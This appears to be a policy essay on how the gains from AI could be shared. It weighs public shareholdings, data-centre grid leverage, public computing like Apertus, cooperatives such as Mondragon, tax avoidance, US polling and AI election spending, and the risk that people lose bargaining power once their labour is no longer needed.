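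The scarcest thing the state can offer is probably electricity. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to join the British grid, and Byrne reports that companies like Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033. Suppose a data centre would earn £100 million a year after costs. Connecting it in 2028 instead of 2033 adds five years of profit, or £500 million, so its owner would gain even after giving the fund shares worth £200 million. The extra profit is the rent on sites and power described earlier, and a company cannot avoid sharing it by moving its headquarters. It could build in a country with a shorter queue, though, which limits how much Britain can ask for. The rent would also shrink if all projects were connected faster, which Byrne also wants.

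Britain already takes some of the risk without a matching share of the gains. In Lanarkshire, the state's National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million of a £300 million loan package for a private data centre, according to the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*. Taxpayers could lose up to £202 million if the developer fails, but a guarantor normally earns only a fee even if the project succeeds. Byrne's principle would require a stake in return, which seems fair.

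The dividend would be small for a long time. A fund of £10 billion, twenty times the present one, would pay each British resident about £4 a year at a 3% payout. The profits on the models would still go abroad, as in the Gulf states. The New Statesman argues that Britain lacks the domestic AI companies to begin a debate like the American one over public stakes. Byrne's fund avoids that problem because the data centres are on British land, whoever owns the models.

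### What public electricity suggests

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe language models as infrastructure in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on the latest version of the Apertus model. They argue that public institutions should build such models openly so that people do not depend on a few providers. Electricity is a useful comparison, because public and private utilities have operated side by side for more than a century.

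In the 1930s President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power plants to serve as a "yardstick". If a public dam sold electricity at cost, customers of private companies could see whether they were overpaying, and their town could threaten to set up its own utility. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (2017), by the economists Carl Kitchens and Taylor Jaworski, compares public and private prices using data from more than 15,000 American markets. For typical households, public utilities were only slightly cheaper than private ones in 1935, and by 1940 the difference had almost disappeared, as one would expect if private companies cut their prices to match. But the government also tightened regulation in those years, so public plants may not have been the only cause.

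About one American in seven buys power from a public utility. These customers have generally paid around a tenth less than those of private companies, and figures from the public utilities' trade association show that they have shorter power cuts. Some of the advantage comes from cheap federal hydropower, tax-free borrowing and compact towns with short power lines, which a public AI company might not have.

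Low-cost hydropower lets Hydro-Québec, owned by the Canadian province of Quebec, charge some of the lowest electricity prices in North America and still pay the province about C$2 billion a year, or roughly C$220 per resident. By contrast, South Africa's state utility, Eskom, neglected maintenance and lost money to corruption, and in 2023 it cut off customers in rotation on most days. Public ownership can lower prices, but it depends on competent managers and on a government that lets the utility charge enough to replace its equipment.

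A public AI model could also hold down private prices, even if it is worse than private models. Suppose the best private model does a job worth $10 to a business, while a public model's result is worth $6. Running the public model costs $1, so the business gains $5 by using it. To compete, the private company must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge at most $5. Since anyone can run Apertus, the state would not need enough data centres to serve every customer. For now, though, companies release open-weight models that are better than Apertus and limit prices more. Apertus would matter most if they stopped doing so.

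### Access is not an income

People without wages would gain from free AI if it replaced things they now pay for, such as tutoring, translation or legal advice. Public ownership could also give them a say in how the system treats them. The Apertus developers publish a charter for how the model should behave, though the universities rather than voters decide what it contains.

Free access to AI does not give a household money for rent. It saves $240 a year for a household that would otherwise pay $20 a month for a subscription, but a family with no income would not have bought one, so that family saves nothing. The public owner also has to choose between selling computing at cost, which leaves no profit to distribute, and charging the market price, which can fund a dividend but ends cheap access.

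In 2024 Altman suggested a way around this, which he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would receive a share of an AI system's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away. The EU's planned gigafactories are far too small to make such shares worth much. If all 600,000 chips ran constantly and the EU divided their time equally among its 450 million people, each person would get less than 12 hours a year on one chip, worth about $35 at $3 an hour. Governments plan to buy at most about a third of the capacity, worth around $12 per person.

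At the same rental price, a quota worth $12,000 a year would require nearly half a chip per person. The EU would need more than 200 million chips, costing about €10 trillion, and that many chips would surely push the rental price down. Whoever owned the data centres, people would still need money from taxes or a public fund.

### Obsolete chips and idle machines

An AI chip may be out of date in a few years, whereas a hydroelectric dam can last a century. At Albrecht's illustrative rate of 30% a year, a chip keeps only about a third of its value after three years and a sixth after five. If two thirds of the gigafactory budget were spent on equipment that lasted five years, replacing it would cost about €4 billion a year, excluding electricity. The rules are already changing with the technology. In November 2026 Brussels began to require more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's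 more expensive ones, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

The EU buys computing time rather than owning the machines, so the consortia bear the risk that the chips become obsolete. But without ownership, the EU cannot set the rules for all the machines, so a government cannot easily avoid the risk and keep control.

Demand is uncertain too. Open Future points out that Europe's own companies and researchers may not need so much computing, so the rules let large foreign cloud companies become the main early customers, and their services need not meet all the sovereignty conditions. Pacific Wave's *The CENIC AI Resource Powers Diverse Disciplines at CENIC Member Campuses* reports that a shared American academic platform had 1,465 chips in 2025 and that people used 800 of them on an average day. Idle chips cost almost as much to own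 as busy ones, so each chip in use cost about 1.8 times as much as it would have at full use.

Colleges that use little AI computing may still need it. Fewer than 3.5% of California's colleges can afford the staff to run their own AI equipment, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2026), whose solution is to let campuses share machines and support staff. This suggests that a public computing programme should spend on technicians and training as well as chips.

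### Politics and duplication

Politicians may also put machines in the wrong places. The EU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven countries, which helps win votes for the budget but makes it harder to train one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Switzerland has a milder problem, which is competition for its public computing. Apertus uses a significant part of it, and its community manager admits this is controversial because climate scientists and physicists want the same machine. Private owners also ration computing, but by price, which would shut out people without an income.

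The hardest objection to public AI models to answer is that companies already supply better ones, some of them free. Supporters reply that company models leave out things that bring in little money. About 40% of the first Apertus model's training data was in languages other than English, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects, compared with an estimated 10% for typical models. Its developers also honoured website owners' requests not to use their pages, and a state agency can inspect what went into the model. AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, chose it partly for that reason. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds that the project trains specialists, few of whom could otherwise work on a modern model as students.

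These are good reasons for a small public project like Apertus, which costs so little that modest benefits would justify it. They are much weaker reasons for spending tens of billions on computing that private companies would also build. Security of supply is a stronger reason, because a foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw its service. But public data centres only partly reduce that dependence, since the chips still come from abroad. SATW notes that Switzerland was lucky to have bought its chips before the American government restricted their export.

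## Cooperatives and commons

Public computing projects such as Switzerland's depend on continued government funding. Cooperatives and commons, which their members or users govern, need neither a state owner nor outside investors. Both could share an AI model fairly easily, but sharing the machines that run it and the income from them is much harder.

### Rules for a shared pasture

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a shared pasture will be ruined. A herder who adds a cow gets all of its milk but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so everyone adds cows until the grass is gone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize for showing that many communities avoid this. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel wrote down a rule that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders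 kept half of the money, which gave him a good reason to count the cows carefully.

Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, also describes experiments in which people who could talk to each other overused a shared resource less, although nothing forced them to keep their word. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she drew eight conditions from the communities that had succeeded. Here they are, applied to a computing cluster that a community might share:

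| Ostrom's condition | What it would mean for shared computing |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | A list of members |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | Quotas that match the cluster's capacity, and fees that pay for new chips |
| Users can change the rules | Members vote on quotas and fees |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Meters record every job, and members can inspect the records |
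| Penalties that start small | Slower service, then suspension |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel of members |
| A government that lets users organise | Legal recognition and a grid connection |
| Small groups within larger ones | Local clusters that lend each other spare capacity |

Monitoring a shared computing cluster would be easier than monitoring the pastures in Törbel, since software can measure computing use more reliably than an official can count cows. Maintaining the cluster would be harder. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can help to clear it, but a cluster needs new chips every few years, and people without wages could contribute neither the work nor the money. The long-lasting commons Ostrom studied were also small, with at most about 15,000 users.

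### Wikipedia and Linux

Unlike a pasture, a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot be overused, because copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. The problem is that somebody has to make them first.

In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, Benkler (2002) studied how large groups make things without managers or market prices, which he called commons-based peer production. It works if a project divides into separate pieces, some of them small, that are easy to combine. Wikipedia meets all three conditions. Correcting a date takes a minute, and another editor can undo a bad change with a click. Programmers also write Linux in separate pieces, which maintainers check and merge. Wikipedia also follows several of Ostrom's conditions. Its editors write most of the rules, usually warn vandals before blocking them, and elect a committee to settle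 the worst disputes.

Benkler also expected peer production to do best where many people already own the necessary equipment. Anyone with a cheap computer can edit Wikipedia, for example. Training a leading AI model fails this condition because it takes thousands of expensive chips, which a few companies own. It is also hard to divide into small pieces because it runs as a single job.

Neither project gives its contributors an income by right. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, and most Linux developers work for companies that use it. Linux is free for anyone to use, but when IBM bought Red Hat, a company that sells support for Linux, for $34 billion in 2019, the money went to Red Hat's shareholders.

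### Who earns the money when the model is free

Suppose a translation agency uses a free open-weight model. It pays a company that runs such models on rented servers. At $3 an hour per chip, a server with eight chips costs that company $24 an hour. The server produces 20 million tokens (pieces of words) an hour, which the company sells at $2 per million, so it takes in $40. The money might be divided like this:

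| Recipient | Per hour | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the model | $16 | Software, staff, idle time and profit |
| The cloud company that owns the server | $11 | Staff, interest and profit |
| Chip and server makers | $10 | A $350,000 server that lasts four years |
| Suppliers of the site and electricity | $3 | Land, building and power |
| The model's developers | $0 | |

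If a closed model of the same quality cost $10 per million tokens, the agency would have paid $200 an hour. The free model saves it $160 of that, and competition may lead agencies to pass much of the saving on to customers. But the remaining $40 goes to the owners of things that people cannot copy.

In one real chain of this kind, Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, was the first commercial customer of a Los Angeles computing service that two investment firms launched in June, according to IT Brief Australia's *Vista launches Vector Core Compute for AI inference* (2026). The service uses chips from Nvidia, SambaNova and Intel. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Together AI and its rival Fireworks each have more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. It also estimates that running models, the part of AI that cannot be free, now takes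 about two thirds of all AI computing, up from one third in 2023.

A cooperative could buy the server and pay about $13 an hour for the equipment, site and power instead of $40. It would need $350,000 at the start and enough members to keep the server busy at least a third of the time, before paying any staff.

Open-weight models are also only a partial commons because users do not govern how they are developed. Companies, many of them Chinese, make most of the best ones. A company cannot take back copies already downloaded, but users have no vote on what the next version will be like or whether it will be open. State-funded models such as Apertus are less vulnerable to changes in business strategy, but their users do not govern them either. A full commons would require users to train models themselves.

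### Training a model together

While training a model, chips in a data centre constantly exchange updates over links hundreds of times faster than an ordinary internet connection. Two projects in 2026 found ways to send much less data.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that scattered participants trained over the internet. Each participant trained a complete copy for 30 steps, then shared a summary of the changes that was more than 146 times smaller than the full record. Software tested whether summaries improved the model, left out the poor ones, and rewarded useful contributors through a blockchain. This is close to Ostrom's monitoring and penalties. The model did slightly better than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023, on two of seven tests and somewhat worse on the other five. Anyone may download and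 use Covenant-72B.

Anyone could also join the training, but the project expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, renting eight for a year would cost about $210,000.

The company Pluralis Research lowered the hardware requirement for taking part by dividing a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven parts, so that each machine had to handle only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Outsiders contributed 330 machines over 40 days, and the network did 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a data centre would have done. This is impressive for machines that joined and left all the time. But the whole run used about $3\times10^{22}$ operations, less than 0.5% of what the first Apertus model took.

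Pluralis let in at most 60 outside machines at once, and only 208 of the 612 applicants took part. The typical machine had 504 gigabytes of working memory, perhaps ten or twenty times as much as a good home computer. Many contributors probably used rented or workplace servers, so this was not quite training by ordinary households.

Dividing the model also suggests a new kind of ownership. If no contributor holds all the parts, nobody can copy the model and leave, and the network can charge for its use and pay its contributors. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes protecting such a model by regularly scrambling the parts, so that those collected at different times do not fit together. In the Pluralis run, however, the company operated some machines for every part and stored regular copies, so it could have assembled the whole model.

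A network like this could pay for training the next model, which is hard for an ordinary commons. But it would do so by charging for something that costs nothing to copy. And if it paid contributors in proportion to their computing power, most of the income would go to whoever owned the most chips.

### Mondragon

Worker cooperatives share income by work instead of by capital. The largest group of them, Mondragon, started in the Basque Country of northern Spain in 1956. Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of €11.3 billion, an average of 71,415 workers and a profit of €619 million, about half of which came from its bank. Members elect their cooperative's governing bodies with one vote each. Each cooperative puts at least 13% of its profit into a fund that it shares with others in its division, partly to cover one another's losses.

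Members of a Mondragon cooperative that has too little work can move to another in the group. When Mondragon's appliance maker, Fagor, went bankrupt in 2013, the group arranged new jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's worker-members. At the end of 2025 the group's welfare fund counted 410 long-term unemployed, compared with about 30,000 active members.

This job security seems to come with lower pay. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (2006), by the economists John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi, compares Italian cooperatives with conventional firms. Wages in the cooperatives were about 14% lower and varied more from year to year, while employment varied less. This suggests that cooperatives often cut pay in bad years instead of dismissing people. Mondragon also keeps pay fairly equal, with top managers usually earning no more than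 about six times what its lowest-paid members earn.

Many people who work for Mondragon are not members. Its supermarket chain, Eroski, has more than 28,200 workers, of whom 8,336 are members. More than a third of the group's industrial workers are in factories outside Spain, where few employees have a vote. A cooperative that hires non-members keeps the profit for its existing members, whose share would shrink with each new member.

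### Why cooperatives struggle to raise money

An investor who puts €10 million into a company expects a say in how it spends the money. A cooperative can offer only one vote or none, so the investor will want a higher return or invest elsewhere. Most cooperatives therefore rely on loans, their own profits and what their members can pay in.

Members may also vote against good investments. Suppose a machine costs €1,000 per member and earns each of them €150 a year for 15 years, or €2,250 in total. A member who will retire in five years would receive only €750, so they should vote against it. A shareholder in the same position could sell the share at a price that reflected the later earnings. Mondragon reduces this problem by crediting part of the profit to personal accounts that members can cash in when they leave.

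Even so, Mondragon invested only €406 million in 2025, about as much as the large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure every ten hours. Anthropic sold almost $120 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026. To raise that much from its workers, Mondragon would have needed about $1.7 million from each of them.

Cooperatives have owned data centres on a smaller scale. In *Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk (2026) studied GAD, which ran computing for cooperative banks in Germany. Merk concludes that such data centres can work when members gain something concrete and financing is stable, but that they tend to turn into ordinary companies as costs rise and the market consolidates. GAD merged into a joint-stock company in 2015.

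### A taxi app and an archive

Platform cooperatives apply the same idea to online services, usually by having the workers or users own the app. The Drivers Cooperative in New York opened to the public in 2021 as a rival to Uber. Tortorici (2026) reports in *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* that in 2022 it had more than 9,000 drivers, 165,000 trips and revenue of $6.1 million. It had raised about $1.9 million from foundations and small investors, and it spent $600,000 that year on the app, which still had serious faults.

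The drivers typically earned $20 to $40 an hour, while the engineers they needed charged $150 to $200. Eventually the app cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as the cooperative had left after paying its drivers. By the summer of 2024 fewer than 50 drivers worked for it full-time, and it had stopped using the app, which its former engineers were adapting for cooperatives in other cities. Tortorici notes that the cooperative was using the app again by September 2025. Tortorici also found more than 60 other platform cooperatives that had closed or become inactive.

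A newer drivers' cooperative in Colorado has about 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month, according to GEO's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*. The Denver newspaper Westword reports that the cooperative keeps 20% of each fare. If the average fare is $25, its share comes to $10,000 a month, a fifth of what the New York app cost to run.

READ-COOP, based in Austria, has done much better. Its Transkribus service uses AI to read old handwriting, and archives and scholars supply transcribed pages to train it. This makes READ-COOP partly a data cooperative, in which members pool data and decide together how to use it. By October 2025 it had 261 members in 36 countries, including large libraries and universities, according to Terras's *Cooperative AI in the Archive*. Transkribus had processed more than 110 million images and served about 5,000 users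 a day.

The cooperative behind Transkribus has had advantages that few others share. European research grants paid for the software's development from 2013 to 2019, and the cooperative's members have rare data and steady budgets. *The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025), written partly by the cooperative's own staff, warns that its success may be an outlier. General-purpose AI models have also begun to compete with it, as Transkribus (2026) acknowledges. The cooperative gives its members a service they need, but not an income.

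### Membership without work

Automation undermines worker cooperatives by shrinking their membership. Suppose 100 members share €6 million a year, or €60,000 each. They then buy robots that cost €3 million a year and do nearly all the work. If 95 members retire and the cooperative replaces none of them, the other five share the remaining €3 million, or €600,000 each. The firm is still a cooperative with one vote per member, but a few rich people now own it. A driverless taxi firm would have no drivers to own it.

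A cooperative for a post-labour economy would have to admit people for some reason other than their work. Some new projects admit people who contribute equipment. Graze, which makes tools for the social network Bluesky, started one called co/core in 2026, in which members run AI models for each other on their own computers. Its rule is "one unit in, one unit out", and a shared pot goes back to the members, as Belshaw explains in *An AI (compute) cooperative*. Graze calls it an experiment. Belshaw planned to test co/core with a group, but Belshaw and Watson (2026), in *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, chose a simpler tool that runs one model across several computers in a room. Exchanging computing power may protect people from a company that raises its prices, but it does not help people without a computer, and members cannot pay rent with the computing power they receive.

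Membership can also rest on use. Customers own the 890 rural electric cooperatives in the United States, which serve about 42 million people and hold assets worth more than $213 billion, according to a proposal for community-owned AI in the Lesaker newsletter. They are the best evidence that cooperatives can run expensive infrastructure, though cheap federal loans paid for much of the early construction. The proposal would have them run AI infrastructure too. But they return a little over $1 billion a year to their members, or about $25 per person, and normally divide it according to how much electricity each member bought. An AI cooperative that worked this way would give no refund to a household with no money to spend on AI.

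Nearly everyone produces data, so a data cooperative could in principle admit the whole population. Its income would depend on whether its members could withhold their data from AI companies. They cannot withdraw text that companies have already used, and one person's messages are easy to replace with another's. Archives and hospitals are in a stronger position because their records are rare. Even a generous deal would pay little at present. Activant puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at $30 billion, and a tenth of that would come to about $9 a year for each American.

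Residence excludes the fewest people, because everyone lives somewhere. A county could own a data centre's land and grid connection and divide the rent among its residents. If it had 20,000 people and earned $20 million a year, each would receive $1,000. A neighbouring city of a million people with no suitable site would receive nothing. If the county pooled 13% of this income, the minimum share that Mondragon's cooperatives pool, and divided it equally among the residents of both places, each person would get about $2.50.

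Some supporters of cooperatives see them as an alternative to waiting for the state. Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, argue that governments have lost much of the capacity to run such systems. That is a good reason to start cooperatives now, and they may well give people better services and more say. But to pay everyone a similar income, local cooperatives would have to pool nearly all their earnings across the country and could not let people opt out. They would then closely resemble the citizens' funds that Walter Korpi proposed in Sweden, and creating them would require a law.

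## Capital flight, political resistance and lost bargaining power

A law that makes AI companies pay is effective only where the state can enforce it, and it will last only while voters can defend it. Companies can move profits or machines abroad, or spend money to stop the law from passing. Even if it passes, it might lapse once owners and governments no longer need anyone's work. Taxes on AI and public shareholdings both face these obstacles, though shareholdings are sometimes less vulnerable to them.

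### Moving profits on paper

Profits are the easiest thing to move, because nothing physical has to leave the country. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of $60 in France, where the tax rate is 25%, and owes $15. It transfers its model's weights to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, which charges the French branch $55 for using them. The company now owes $1.25 in France and $2.75 abroad, or $4 in total. Tax authorities check whether such a fee matches what unrelated companies would pay, but there are few comparable licences for frontier models.

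Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019* (2022) that multinationals moved nearly $1 trillion to tax havens in 2019, about 37% of the profits they made outside their home countries. This cost governments about a tenth of their corporate tax revenue.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays less, another country can collect the difference. In the example, this adds 10% of the $55 and raises the total to $9.50. But the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, calculated in 2023 that exceptions had cut the expected gain from nearly 10% of corporate tax revenue to less than 5%. In January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries collect the difference, though a haven may still charge the 15% itself.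 Most of the leading AI model makers are American, so the agreement is weakest for them.

### Moving machines

A company rarely ships a data centre abroad, but it can build the next one in another country and stop replacing the chips in the old one. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this much faster. Take an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor reinvests all returns in the other country, capital there will be twice as large after

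$$t = \frac{\ln 1.5}{r}$$

years, where $r$ is the return. At 5% that takes about eight years. At 100%, which is conceivable if robots build more robots, it takes about five months.

Today, factories also stay where they are because they need skilled workers nearby, and robots would remove that need. Eventually some machines might operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

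Large countries can now pressure tax havens because havens have small economies. Trammell and Patel warn that if a haven could grow by attracting machines instead of people, it might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land can't move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them can't raise more than that. For now, though, a shortage of electricity limits where data centres can go, as the queue to connect to Britain's grid shows.

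### Moving owners

Some rich people emigrate to avoid taxes, but not many. Wossnig cites research by Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues, who found in Scandinavian data that raising a wealth tax by one percentage point reduces the number of very wealthy residents by about 2%.

Hiding wealth seems to be a bigger problem than people moving away. Marius Brülhart and colleagues found in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (2022) that when a Swiss canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. Only about a quarter of that rise came from people moving. Swiss banks do not report their customers' holdings to the tax office, so hiding wealth is unusually easy there. Wossnig's simulation, in which wealth taxes sharply reduced inequality, assumes that a 2% tax shrinks declared wealth by only about 1.5%. That seems optimistic for private companies,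 which are hard to value.

Exit taxes discourage leaving. The United States taxes most people worth $2 million or more who give up their citizenship as if they had sold all their assets the day before. A founder with $10 billion of untaxed gains would owe about $2.4 billion. Since 2024 Norway has required people who leave to pay tax on their gains within 12 years. These taxes apply only to gains made before departure, so they give founders a reason to leave early. They also don't reach companies started abroad.

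### Taxing customers

Customers are much less likely to move than companies. Since 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their British revenue, and the tax now raises roughly £800 million a year. A similar levy on AI revenue would apply to a foreign company even if it had no office in the country. A levy paid in shares could also be based on sales, as Garman's supershares would be.

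The American investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge on every token an AI model processes. Wossnig reports two objections. Companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could count fewer, and the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year, so any fixed charge would soon be far too high. A tax on revenue avoids both problems.

The main weakness of sales levies is that other countries can retaliate. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries that acted together would be harder to threaten, but each would gain by staying out and attracting the companies.

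### Why a shareholder still collects

A 21% profits tax on a company that earns $100 and a 21% stake in that company are each worth $21 to the state. If the company moves $80 of the profit to a haven with no tax, the tax brings in only $4.20. The stake is still worth $21, because shareholders own the whole group's profit, wherever its accountants record it. Shareholders would gain from the tax avoidance if other countries had been taxing the $80. Moving the headquarters or the data centres would not reduce the state's share of the profit. This is why Trammell and Ho see an advantage in shares over taxes.

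The protection has gaps. Managers can sell the company's output cheaply to another firm they own, as Russian oil managers did. The founders can leave and start a company in which the state has no shares. The country the company moves to can also interfere. The United States normally exempts foreign governments from tax on dividends from American shares. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have ended this exemption for countries with taxes it considered unfair to American firms, though Congress dropped the provision. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. A small country's AI fund would therefore depend on good relations with Washington.

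### What Americans tell pollsters

In July 2026 newspapers reported that 69% of Americans wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. The number comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. The survey told 849 of them, chosen at random, that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 21% strongly supported the idea while 48% somewhat supported it. It told the other 841 that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% of them were in favour.

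The margin of error for each half is about 4 points, so the gap between 69% and 64% could be chance. Sanders's name seems to matter more to Republicans, whose support fell from 59% to 48% when they saw it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026).

The published results include no "unsure" answer, and the question mentioned no costs, such as losses in people's pension savings. Other wordings get very different answers. Opinion Today (2026) quotes a July poll by the television channel CNBC in which only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, while 49% thought it inappropriate and 32% were undecided. The question was about companies in general and named the government as the owner, which sounds quite different from a fund that belongs to the public. In August 2025, 62% of respondents to a survey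 in The Washington Times (2025) backed government stakes in companies that matter for national security and receive taxpayers' money.

Most Americans want a share of AI wealth, but they tend to prefer cash to public ownership. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that nearly every group's first choice was a payment funded by a tax on AI profits, and only the youngest leaned towards public stakes and funds. Support for public ownership is therefore weak, and an expensive campaign might well reverse it, as the employers' campaign did in Sweden.

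### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies could afford such a campaign. According to Roll Call, Sanders said the companies' ability to spend against opponents in elections hindered his conversations with executives. Most of the money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

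The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their most expensive contest was the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

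Leading the Future made its largest bet on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in November after groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency money together and finds that the side this money backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. However, most of the money in those races came from cryptocurrency companies, including $64 million in Ohio.

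These defeats provide little evidence about public ownership, because the two networks were fighting over regulation. An advertisement in Kansas came closest to raising the issue, warning that Sanders and other politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost.

The spending may also have bought loyalty and access. Most of the races the two industries spent money on were for safe seats, although these races received only a little over a quarter of the money. White thinks the donors give fairly small sums to near-certain winners partly to gain their loyalty. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found in 2016 that members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting if they knew the people requesting it were donors.

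Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Sanders would still have to reintroduce his bill in January and win over colleagues, and Trump, who prefers stakes acquired by agreement, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a compulsory levy is very unlikely before 2029.

### Does policy follow majorities?

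Even solid majorities often fail to get what they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared polls on 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. They reported that changes with 80% support happened within about four years only 43% of the time. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on policy.

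Other researchers think this overstates the power of the rich. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the issues studied. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time.

A levy on shares is probably harder to pass than the average policy. It would take a great deal from a small group that can easily organise, and give each voter about $1,000 a year. Gilens and Page also found that the American political system favours leaving things as they are. Alaska's dividend suggests that the same tendency could protect a fund once it exists, because opponents would then have to change the law.

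### Workers, soldiers and votes

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because workers, crowded together in industrial cities, could threaten revolution. Elites could go back on a promise of higher pay or poor relief, but giving people the vote made the promise credible. War also led elites to make concessions. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage link the steepest taxes on the rich to mass conscription, since governments that drafted ordinary people had to ask the rich to sacrifice too. The top American income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918.

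If elites made these concessions because they needed people, they might stop making them when machines do the work and the fighting. Ben Garfinkel asked in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether democracy would then fade, since it has been rare for most of history. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry to companies and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to run them, so institutions that no longer need people could drift away from human interests without anyone planning it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a faster route, in which a small group seizes power. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, but robot soldiers that obeyed one leader would not refuse.

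Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose work employers do not value. Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, spend about 8% of their output on public pensions. But pensioners used to work, they vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Benefits for disabled people of working age are a better test, because this group is small and has little economic power. OECD countries spend about 2% of output on them, so countries can be generous to people without bargaining power. But in those countries a working majority pays for a minority. In a post-labour economy a few owners would have to support nearly everyone else, though if output had grown enough, that might cost them a smaller share of their income.

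Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because the state would no longer need to reward hard work. They also think people who were not needed for production could keep power if they were able to stop or damage it. One way to give them that ability is a right to shut off some of the machines, which Trammell and Ho rank as the strongest form of control.

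India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when few of its people worked in industry, so democracy does not strictly depend on factory workers. But nobody has seen a democracy that did not need its people's labour, which is a good reason to take seriously the risk that people could lose political power in a post-labour economy.

### When the state is the owner

Public ownership does not remove this danger, because a government funded by dividends needs its citizens less than one funded by taxes on their wages. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this problem *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), after the "resource curse" that many scholars see in countries rich in oil. Governments with oil revenue can pay for an army and an administration without investing in their people or asking for their consent. Michael Ross calculated in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were 50% more likely than other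 countries to have autocratic rulers. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who tracked countries over many decades, found no sign in a 2011 study that oil made them less democratic.

Kuwait shows that a state can provide for its citizens while limiting their say in government. Its oil pays for public jobs, health care and generous subsidies, and it has one of the oldest sovereign wealth funds. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which is probably why its parliament still controls its oil fund.

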